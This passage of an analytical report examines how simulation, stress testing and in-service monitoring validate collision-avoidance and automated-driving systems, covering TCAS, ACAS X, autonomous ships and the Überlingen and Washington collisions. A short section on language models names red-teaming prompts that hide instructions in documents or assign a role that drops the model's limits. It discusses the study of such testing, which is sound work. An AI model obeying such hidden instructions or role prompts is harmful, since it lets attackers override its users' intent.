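- use simulation, track tests and road trials to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after release

The duty to keep monitoring fills a gap that EUROCONTROL found in its safety case for TCAS.

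The rules come in two forms. A UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of the formal notice, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News expected it to take effect sooner, after about a month.

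Both documents take a different approach from the standard for ACAS Xa. *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session reports. In them, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. This suits systems that differ widely in design, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Two manufacturers could both make a convincing case without producing any numbers a regulator could compare.

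China's representative described a national regulation that follows the global draft but has additional and more specific provisions. The European Union already has type-approval rules, available on EUR-Lex, that set parameters for the traffic scenarios manufacturers and authorities should consider and criteria for judging simulator results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US road safety agency NHTSA submitted a document to the UN working group in October 2026 that lists a safety case among its potential chapters.

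A simulator's credibility depends on what its developers use it for. A simulator that models braking well may model rain on a camera lens badly. An amendment proposed on 10 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Track tests can then check the results within that scope. If the simulator predicts that a car will stop two metres short of an obstacle and the real car stops one metre short, every simulated near miss with less than a metre to spare becomes doubtful.

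### When does a collision count as a failure?

The UN rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this standard. They may combine several approaches, and none is presumed better than the others.

The choice of driver used as the standard can decide whether a collision counts as a failure. Suppose another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared loses 10 metres of the gap while reacting and 8.3 metres while braking, which leaves 1.7 metres between the cars. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 23.3 metres and hits the other car. If an automated car also hits it, the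 automated car has failed by the standard of the quicker-reacting driver but not by that of the slower one.

With an agreed driver model, analysts could produce something close to a risk ratio. They would simulate the same scenarios with the automated car and with the model driver, then divide the automated car's number of collisions by the model driver's. The result would depend on the assumed reaction time, much as the risk ratio for TCAS depends on the assumed pilot response. The analysts would also need realistic weights for the scenarios.

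Stress tests of cars also raise the question of blame. In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crosswalk. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel report in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* that a neural network found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. But in many of the failures, people behaved irrationally, so developers have to separate these cases from real mistakes by the car.

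The UN working group's agenda for its session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes the driver standard and end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. If a car has a separate detector, engineers can set a limit on the objects it misses, as Pai did for airport signs. An end-to-end network may have no intermediate output like this to test, so more of the evidence has to come from complete drives.

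### Testing a ship made of sealed parts

Different companies may supply a ship's engine, steering and navigation systems, and they may not want to reveal how their products work. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, from November 2026, deals with this by linking separate simulators, each packaged as a program that hides its inner workings. The programs exchange values at set times. The autopilot sends a rudder command, the collision-avoidance program passes it on or replaces it, and the hull program calculates how the ship moves.

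The collision-avoidance system in the experiment is deliberately simple. It predicts how close each of two other ships will come and gives each a risk score. It reacts to the ship with the highest score by reducing to half throttle and turning right by a fixed angle. It can react to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about before they began.

A neural network steers the other two ships to cause a collision. It can give each ship up to five new waypoints, each defined by a distance and a turn of at most 30 degrees. It can choose the next waypoint only when the ship comes within 300 metres of its current one. Some earlier tests allowed changes to a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, which produced jagged tracks that no real ship would follow.

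The researchers trained the network on 100 traffic situations from a generator developed by DNV, a Norwegian company that sets standards for ships. Each training run covered 10 million decisions and typically took more than five days on 64 processor cores. Over five runs, the trained network caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of the situations.

Like the 18% for ACAS X, this figure measures the success of the search, not the risk at sea. It also depends on the starting positions. In two of the situations examined, the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach their target, so the absence of a collision is not evidence that the collision-avoidance system works well.

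The researchers gave the network a memory of earlier observations because the sealed programs show only part of the ship's state. Without memory, the network caused collisions in 65.2% of situations, 1.6 percentage points less than with it. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.4 points, so the five runs do not show that memory raises the average. Results varied less with memory (64% to 69%) than without it (58% to 71%).

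When the researchers made the ship turn left to avoid others instead of right, the already trained network caused collisions in only 19% of situations, down from 68%. Most of this drop occurred because the network had been trained against a ship that turned right. After the researchers trained it for another 10 million decisions, with each version of the system in about half of the runs, it caused collisions in 55% of situations with either version. Developers who update a collision-avoidance system therefore have to retrain the network before they run the search again, or they could easily mistake a similar drop for a large gain in safety.

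The study measures success on the same 100 situations it uses for training, so it does not establish how well the network would do in new ones. Unlike AST for aircraft, the search does not look for the most likely collisions. The network receives a higher reward for avoiding abrupt changes between successive turns and for heading towards an interception, so the search favours collisions with smooth tracks, which may or may not be common. The researchers chose the bell curve that scores the turns, whereas the ACAS X tests used probabilities from recorded traffic. Recorded ship tracks could supply similar probabilities for ships.

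### Stress-testing an autonomous ferry

Vatle and colleagues tested an earlier version of the navigation system for milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry. In September 2022, the ferry began a three-week public trial in Trondheim, Norway, in which it made 400 crossings and carried about 1,500 passengers. Even if no crossing had an accident, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the accident rate as high as about one in 130 crossings.

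The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels by changing its speed. In the first searches, most failures were collisions in which another vessel rammed the ferry while it was stationary. The team did not regard these as failures of collision avoidance, so it redefined a failure as a collision while the ferry is moving. This removes many cases in which the ferry could do nothing, but it also excludes any where the ferry's mistake was to stop in the wrong place.

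These tests also counted a "collision" without contact, whenever the ferry entered a diamond-shaped zone around the other vessel. The zone extended 32.5 metres ahead of that vessel and 22.5 metres in the other directions, to allow for the size of both vessels and add a safety margin. It is a reasonable counterpart to a near mid-air collision. However, aviation has standard dimensions for that event, while the ferry's testers used the settings of one planner.

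The team ran 50,000 simulations with each of two methods. The first had access to the simulator's state and directly set the other vessel's speed and heading. It found 4,493 failures (9.0%). The second controlled only the random seeds, as in the ACAS X tests, and found 4,035 (8.1%). Hiding the simulator's internals therefore reduced the number of failures found only slightly, which is useful for suppliers who want to keep their software secret.

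Some failures reveal more about the ferry than others. In one, a vessel heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, and hit it seven seconds later. At its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the ferry could have moved only 8.4 metres in that time, much less than the width of the zone, so no speed planner could guarantee avoiding a collision after such a turn.

In a more informative failure, the ferry was caught between two vessels and planned to pass behind one of them, which was turning sharply. The planner receives new tracks every four seconds. It had an update at 52 seconds, and the collision came at 55.6 seconds, just before the next update was due. Engineers could rerun the encounter with more frequent updates to find out whether the delay caused the collision.

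Vatle and colleagues conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour. The failure counts alone do not support this, because the search was designed to cause collisions. Showing that every failure required irrational behaviour by other vessels would be stronger evidence, but the team examined only a few hand-picked failures in detail.

The search also looked only for collisions. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea rely more on changes of course than on changes of speed, so a ferry that only changes speed does not fully comply with them. It could break a rule in every encounter without the search recording a failure. Vatle and colleagues mention another example, in which the ferry stops for a stationary object and stays there indefinitely, which a search for collisions would count as safe.

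### Flight management software

The methods also work for systems that don't deal with other traffic. An aircraft's flight management system calculates its route, using a trajectory predictor to turn a list of waypoints into straight lines and curved turns for the autopilot to follow. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a predictor still in development at GE Aviation.

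They had an unusually clear failure event, which required no judgement about blame or realistic behaviour. The length of a turn should equal its radius multiplied by the angle it covers, so a failure occurred when the predicted length differed from this product by more than 10 ft.

The team simulated flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints each. The distance and direction to each waypoint came from bell curves that an expert had set, and the winds came from curves fitted to weather data. The predictor needs the whole flight plan before it can calculate anything, so the search chose all the waypoints first and received its reward at the end. The team also ran two kinds of random sampling and the cross-entropy method:

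| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a database of real procedures | 0 | None |
| Random waypoints | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

Many of the 4,394 failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row, so the number of separate faults is smaller. Other failures had waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one example they were 486 ft apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

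The absence of failures on real routes suggests that the fault is rare in normal use, though not that it is harmless. The model spaced its random waypoints an average of 50 nautical miles apart, with a standard deviation of 30, so it sometimes put two very close together. How often this happens in service depends on the flight plans that operators enter, which the expert's bell curves do not describe. Moss and colleagues note that engineers would have to run each failure through the complete flight management system to find out whether it affected the flight.

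The team gave the failures to the predictor's developers so that they could correct the software before release. Certification still relied on tests of written requirements under DO-178C. A search can find a fault that no requirement mentions, but a list of failures does not show that the software meets its requirements, as the standard demands. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, however, Vatle and colleagues write that stress testing contributed to the certification case.

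### Language models

Developers of language models also search for failures, for instance with prompts that hide instructions in a document or ask the model to play a role in which its usual limits do not apply. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but the rest of the aviation method is hard to apply. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and may depend on a supplier that changes the model without notice. Without an agreed distribution of prompts, nobody can say which failure is the most likely or reweight the results of an attack to estimate a failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 hostile prompts succeed, the 5% rate applies only to that set of prompts, and a more skilful tester could raise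 it without any change to the model. Two reviewers may also disagree about how many of the 50 were harmful if they have not agreed what counts as a failure. As one alternative, Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe comparing the AI system with an existing human or automated system, which resembles a risk ratio. But the comparison still needs a representative set of tasks and a definition of harm, and the existing system may never have gone through a safety assessment. A narrower use, such as scoring bids for government contracts, makes the tasks and the harm easier to specify, but the result then applies only to that use and to the version of the model tested.

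## What does the simulation leave unverified?

The simulated results for airborne collision avoidance depend on assumptions about how crews respond, where the system is allowed to act, and what traffic it will meet. Further simulation cannot check these assumptions. Designers and testers may also share a mistaken assumption. Accident investigations and service records show where such assumptions have failed.

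### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's official account. Both aircraft carried TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes the sequence:

1. Both aircraft were flying level at 36,000 ft on converging tracks. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft.
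2. As the Tupolev began to descend, its TCAS issued a "climb" RA. The crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed.
3. The Boeing's TCAS issued the matching "descend" RA, and its crew followed it.
4. The Boeing's TCAS then called for a faster descent, and the crew followed that too. The controller, who had received no reply from the Tupolev, repeated the instruction, and its crew descended faster.
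5. The Tupolev's TCAS issued an "increase climb" RA eight seconds before the aircraft collided at about 34,900 ft.

A reversal might have prevented the collision by sending the Boeing up once the Tupolev was clearly going down. Version 7.0 of TCAS could reverse an RA only once. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), that version also could not issue a reversal while the vertical gap between two converging aircraft stayed below 100 ft. Its designers wanted the logic to establish which aircraft was higher before changing its advice. Both aircraft were descending at Überlingen, so this rule blocked the reversal.

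Espindle and colleagues write that the reversal logic in version 7.0 rested on assumptions and engineering judgement that engineers had to reconsider after experience in service. They also note that every encounter model before 2008 allowed only one manoeuvre per encounter. The Tupolev crew, however, began a descent and later steepened it.

Analysts on a EUROCONTROL project had, however, used simulation to predict the flaw early in 2000. It then contributed to a near collision between a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 over Japan in January 2001, which injured people on board, and to the Überlingen collision 17 months later. The simulations could show that the logic would fail if a crew flew against its resolution advisory in this way, but not how often crews would do so.

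Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is moving against the RA. If it is, TCAS can reverse the RA even when the two aircraft are close in altitude, and the other aircraft's TCAS reverses to match. At Überlingen, the crew that was descending against its RA would have received a "descend" RA, and the Boeing would have received a "climb" RA. New aircraft in European airspace did not need version 7.1 until March 2012 (EUROCONTROL, *Version 7.1 is coming*, 2012), 12 years after analysts predicted the flaw.

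### How often do pilots follow the advice?

The Tupolev crew had a conflicting instruction from a controller, but pilots often don't follow RAs in less dramatic circumstances. In the service data Stroeve cites, the share of RAs not followed ranges from about 10% in Europe to 38% near large US airports.

One cause was the wording. Version 6.04a of TCAS told pilots to "reduce climb" or "reduce descent", but some understood "climb" or "descend" and climbed or descended faster. Version 7.0 replaced both phrases with "adjust vertical speed", but some pilots still increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. EUROCONTROL says that "adjust vertical speed" RAs made up two-thirds of all RAs in European airspace. A simulated pilot receives a target vertical speed instead of a spoken phrase, so running more simulated encounters would not have shown that the phrases were confusing.

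Remote pilots have a harder task, because ACAS Xu, the variant for large drones, advises turns as well as climbs and descents. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, summarise trials in which people flew simulated drones with an early version of the system:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliance with vertical RAs, first and later | 94% |
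| Compliance with the first horizontal RA | 94% |
| Compliance with horizontal RAs from the fourth update | Below 50% |
| Average response time to an RA | 2.8 seconds |
| Range of response times | Under 1 second to over 10 seconds |

The trial researchers attributed the fall in compliance to the large number of updates. A validation study that applied one compliance rate to every RA would miss this pattern. Pilots tended to ignore advice late in encounters, after the system had changed its instructions several times, and these encounters are probably among the more difficult ones. The average response was quicker than the five seconds that validation studies usually assume for a first RA, but the slowest took more than twice as long.

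Stroeve and colleagues then simulated pairs of drones with ACAS Xu and varied the model of the remote pilot. With some settings and encounter geometries, the drones turned back and forth and failed to pass each other. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, an earlier version of the work by Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, recommends that validation studies show good performance across a range of models and settings. The researchers also note that a 2019 evaluation of ACAS Xu did not describe its remote pilot model, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on it.

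### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army helicopter half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Only the jet had TCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), concludes that TCAS operated as designed but could not prevent the collision.

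TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no RA. It suppresses all RAs below 900 ft above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 ft when it is climbing. A jet descending at 700 ft per minute spends its last 77 seconds of flight below 900 ft, near an airport where other traffic is common. RAs cannot reduce the risk during that time, even if the average risk ratio is low.

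The airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were busy turning towards the runway at night, and the alert was only the words "traffic, traffic", with no direction. Flight recorders indicate that they saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. The benefit EUROCONTROL credits to traffic advisories depends on whether the crew has time to look and can pick out the other aircraft against the background.

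The height limits originally made sense because early versions of TCAS reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground to take off, and issued needless RAs to aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such alerts easier to avoid, but nobody adjusted the limits, and ACAS Xa has the same ones.

For the investigation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, using at least 100 runs for each combination and varying the sensor errors. The results, compared with TCAS at its current limits, were:

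| Equipment | Lowest height for RAs on the jet | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet | 300 ft | Risk of an NMAC more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Current limits | No RA, but a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | 300 ft | Risk more than 90% lower |
| TCAS on the jet, ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Current limits | Risk more than 50% lower |

ACAS Xr, the variant for rotorcraft, is still in development. The draft version stops giving advice below 200 ft, so it could not alert the helicopter crew in some runs.

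These percentages apply to one encounter, and the simulated pilots obeyed every RA. The runs do not show how often lower limits would cause needless RAs at busy airports, or how often an RA close to the ground would create a new danger. The NTSB therefore asks the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and require them only if they prove safe.

In a letter to the FAA on 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) also recommends:

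- ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS
- ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published
- receivers for the positions that other aircraft broadcast, with alerts that the crew can hear
- traffic advisories that announce the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not by itself have produced a resolution advisory in this encounter. The NTSB's report also lists no ACAS Xa equipment sold for this family of jets.

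### When traffic and equipment change

Katz and colleagues write that the design of TCAS depends closely on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s. As traffic grew, TCAS began to issue many more needless alerts, especially near busy airports. Drones and electric aircraft that take off vertically fit those assumptions even less well, because they can hover or change speed in ways that airliners cannot.

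Denser traffic also makes encounters among three aircraft a larger share of all encounters. If aircraft move independently, doubling the number in the air doubles the encounters per flight hour. The chance that a third aircraft is nearby also doubles, so three-aircraft encounters become four times as frequent per flight hour. With twice as many flight hours, their total number rises eightfold. EUROCONTROL left three-aircraft encounters out of its risk simulations for ACAS Xa, so its risk figures become less complete as traffic grows.

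Equipment on other aircraft may also not work as the simulation assumes. The NTSB found that eight of the 25 helicopters in the Army battalion involved in the Washington collision, including the one that crashed, had no recent history of broadcasting their positions. All eight had received new transponders in 2023 and had a wrong setting. This made no difference to the collision, because the jet could not receive such broadcasts. Faulty settings would matter more with ACAS X, which uses the broadcasts to improve its tracking. EUROCONTROL's estimate that ACAS Xa reduces risk by 16% to 24% depends on whether intruders broadcast their positions, so the benefit might be smaller if some aircraft officially listed as equipped have faulty settings. Someone could also transmit false data deliberately, and an encounter model based on ordinary traffic can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

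### Mistakes shared by the design and the tests

Stroeve warns that a mistake shared by the models used for design and for approval would go unnoticed, and the tests of the new reversal logic came close to this problem. According to Espindle and colleagues, the first study used three encounter models: a European one, an international one with some US data, and an older US one from MITRE. Their data came from different places and periods, but all three allowed only one manoeuvre per encounter. Agreement among the models was useful evidence against a mistake in any one data set, but not against a mistake in that shared assumption.

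Shared assumptions weaken a second check. Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of leaving out an important hazard. If the models are independent, the chance that both leave it out is 1%. If the second model copies half of the first one's assumptions, that chance rises to 5.5% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%).

The usual reply is that testers also use independent encounters and flight tests. This reply is fairly strong for the reversal logic. The 2008 US model let aircraft manoeuvre at any time, and the new version of the logic still did better than the old one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also tested the change on encounters designed to make TCAS fail, not only on encounters drawn from a model of the airspace. Because these two tests are so different, the improvement is unlikely to have come from the one-manoeuvre limit.

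The reply is weaker for ACAS Xa because the European encounter model keeps much of the US model's structure. Flight tests can check the sensor models, but the pilots know that a resolution advisory (RA) is coming, so the tests cannot show how an ordinary, tired crew will respond to an unexpected one.

Replaying real encounters is a more direct check. Espindle and colleagues took encounters with "adjust vertical speed" RAs that a radar near Boston had recorded and ran them through their simulator, along with other aircraft nearby. They could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded RA sequences and surrounding traffic. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a small difference in the measured track can change the advice. An average over many encounters may still be accurate if these differences cancel out. But the researchers assessed the effect of version 7.1 on the encounters that matched,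 which may not be typical of the rest.

### What monitoring in service has found

When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can send details of it to ground stations. Analysts combine these messages with radar tracks to find out what the system advised, what the crew did and how close the aircraft came.

In Europe, this monitoring confirmed the reversal flaw. Besides the accidents in Japan and at Überlingen, EUROCONTROL counted eight cases over five years in which only chance prevented a collision. Analysts identified these cases only when they searched specifically for reversal failures. A further search of British and French data from 2009, covering 3.4 million flight hours, found two more reversal failures and two cases in which pilots told to "adjust vertical speed" had adjusted it in the wrong direction.

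EUROCONTROL converted such counts into a collision risk without waiting for collisions:

collision risk per flight hour = events per flight hour × probability that an event ends in a collision

Combining the new events with older ones gave 9.8 collisions per billion flight hours, or one in Europe every 7.5 years. That is about ten times the tolerable rate of one per billion for catastrophic equipment failures. An earlier calculation gave one every three years.

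Both estimates are rough. For a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so reversal failures could be eight times less frequent than the 2009 count suggests or nearly four times more frequent. The case for upgrading TCAS does not depend on a precise figure, because even an eightfold reduction in the overall estimate would leave it slightly above the tolerable rate.

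The United States also collected a great deal of data before the Washington collision. The NTSB lists several sources for the area around the airport:

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Ground receivers for RAs | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 RAs a month within 10 nautical miles |
| Automated risk reports | October 2021 to December 2024 | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 ft of each other 390 times a month |
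| Radar tracks along two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 ft |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters |

Nobody was actively monitoring the RA recordings, and the FAA had not used the radar tracks to count close encounters. The automated system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. After a near miss nearby in 2013, airport controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the change.

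TCAS issues no RA to an aircraft descending below 900 ft, so RA recordings cannot include encounters like the fatal one, though radar tracks can. Operators' reports cover only some of the RAs that TCAS does issue. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a US rule that requires operators to report RAs in high-altitude airspace, but elsewhere only if obeying the RA was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.

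The NTSB recommends an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. Prompt notice could help quickly, because most helicopter operators near Washington did not know that their aircraft were triggering RAs on airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

### How long would service data take to confirm the risk?

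Even complete monitoring would need decades to confirm a very low collision rate. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion flight hours requires three billion hours without a collision. The world's jets would take 40 years to fly that many. At the present collision rate, they would be expected to have four or five collisions in that time.

Comparing two systems takes even longer. Suppose ACAS Xa reduces the current collision rate by 20%, roughly the benefit EUROCONTROL found in simulation. Detecting that reduction at two standard errors would take about 52 billion flight hours, or nearly 700 years of the world's jet traffic.

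Analysts can check the assumptions behind the simulations much sooner with service data. For example, if pilots follow 90% of RAs, 900 independent RAs are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. European aircraft receive that many in about seven weeks.
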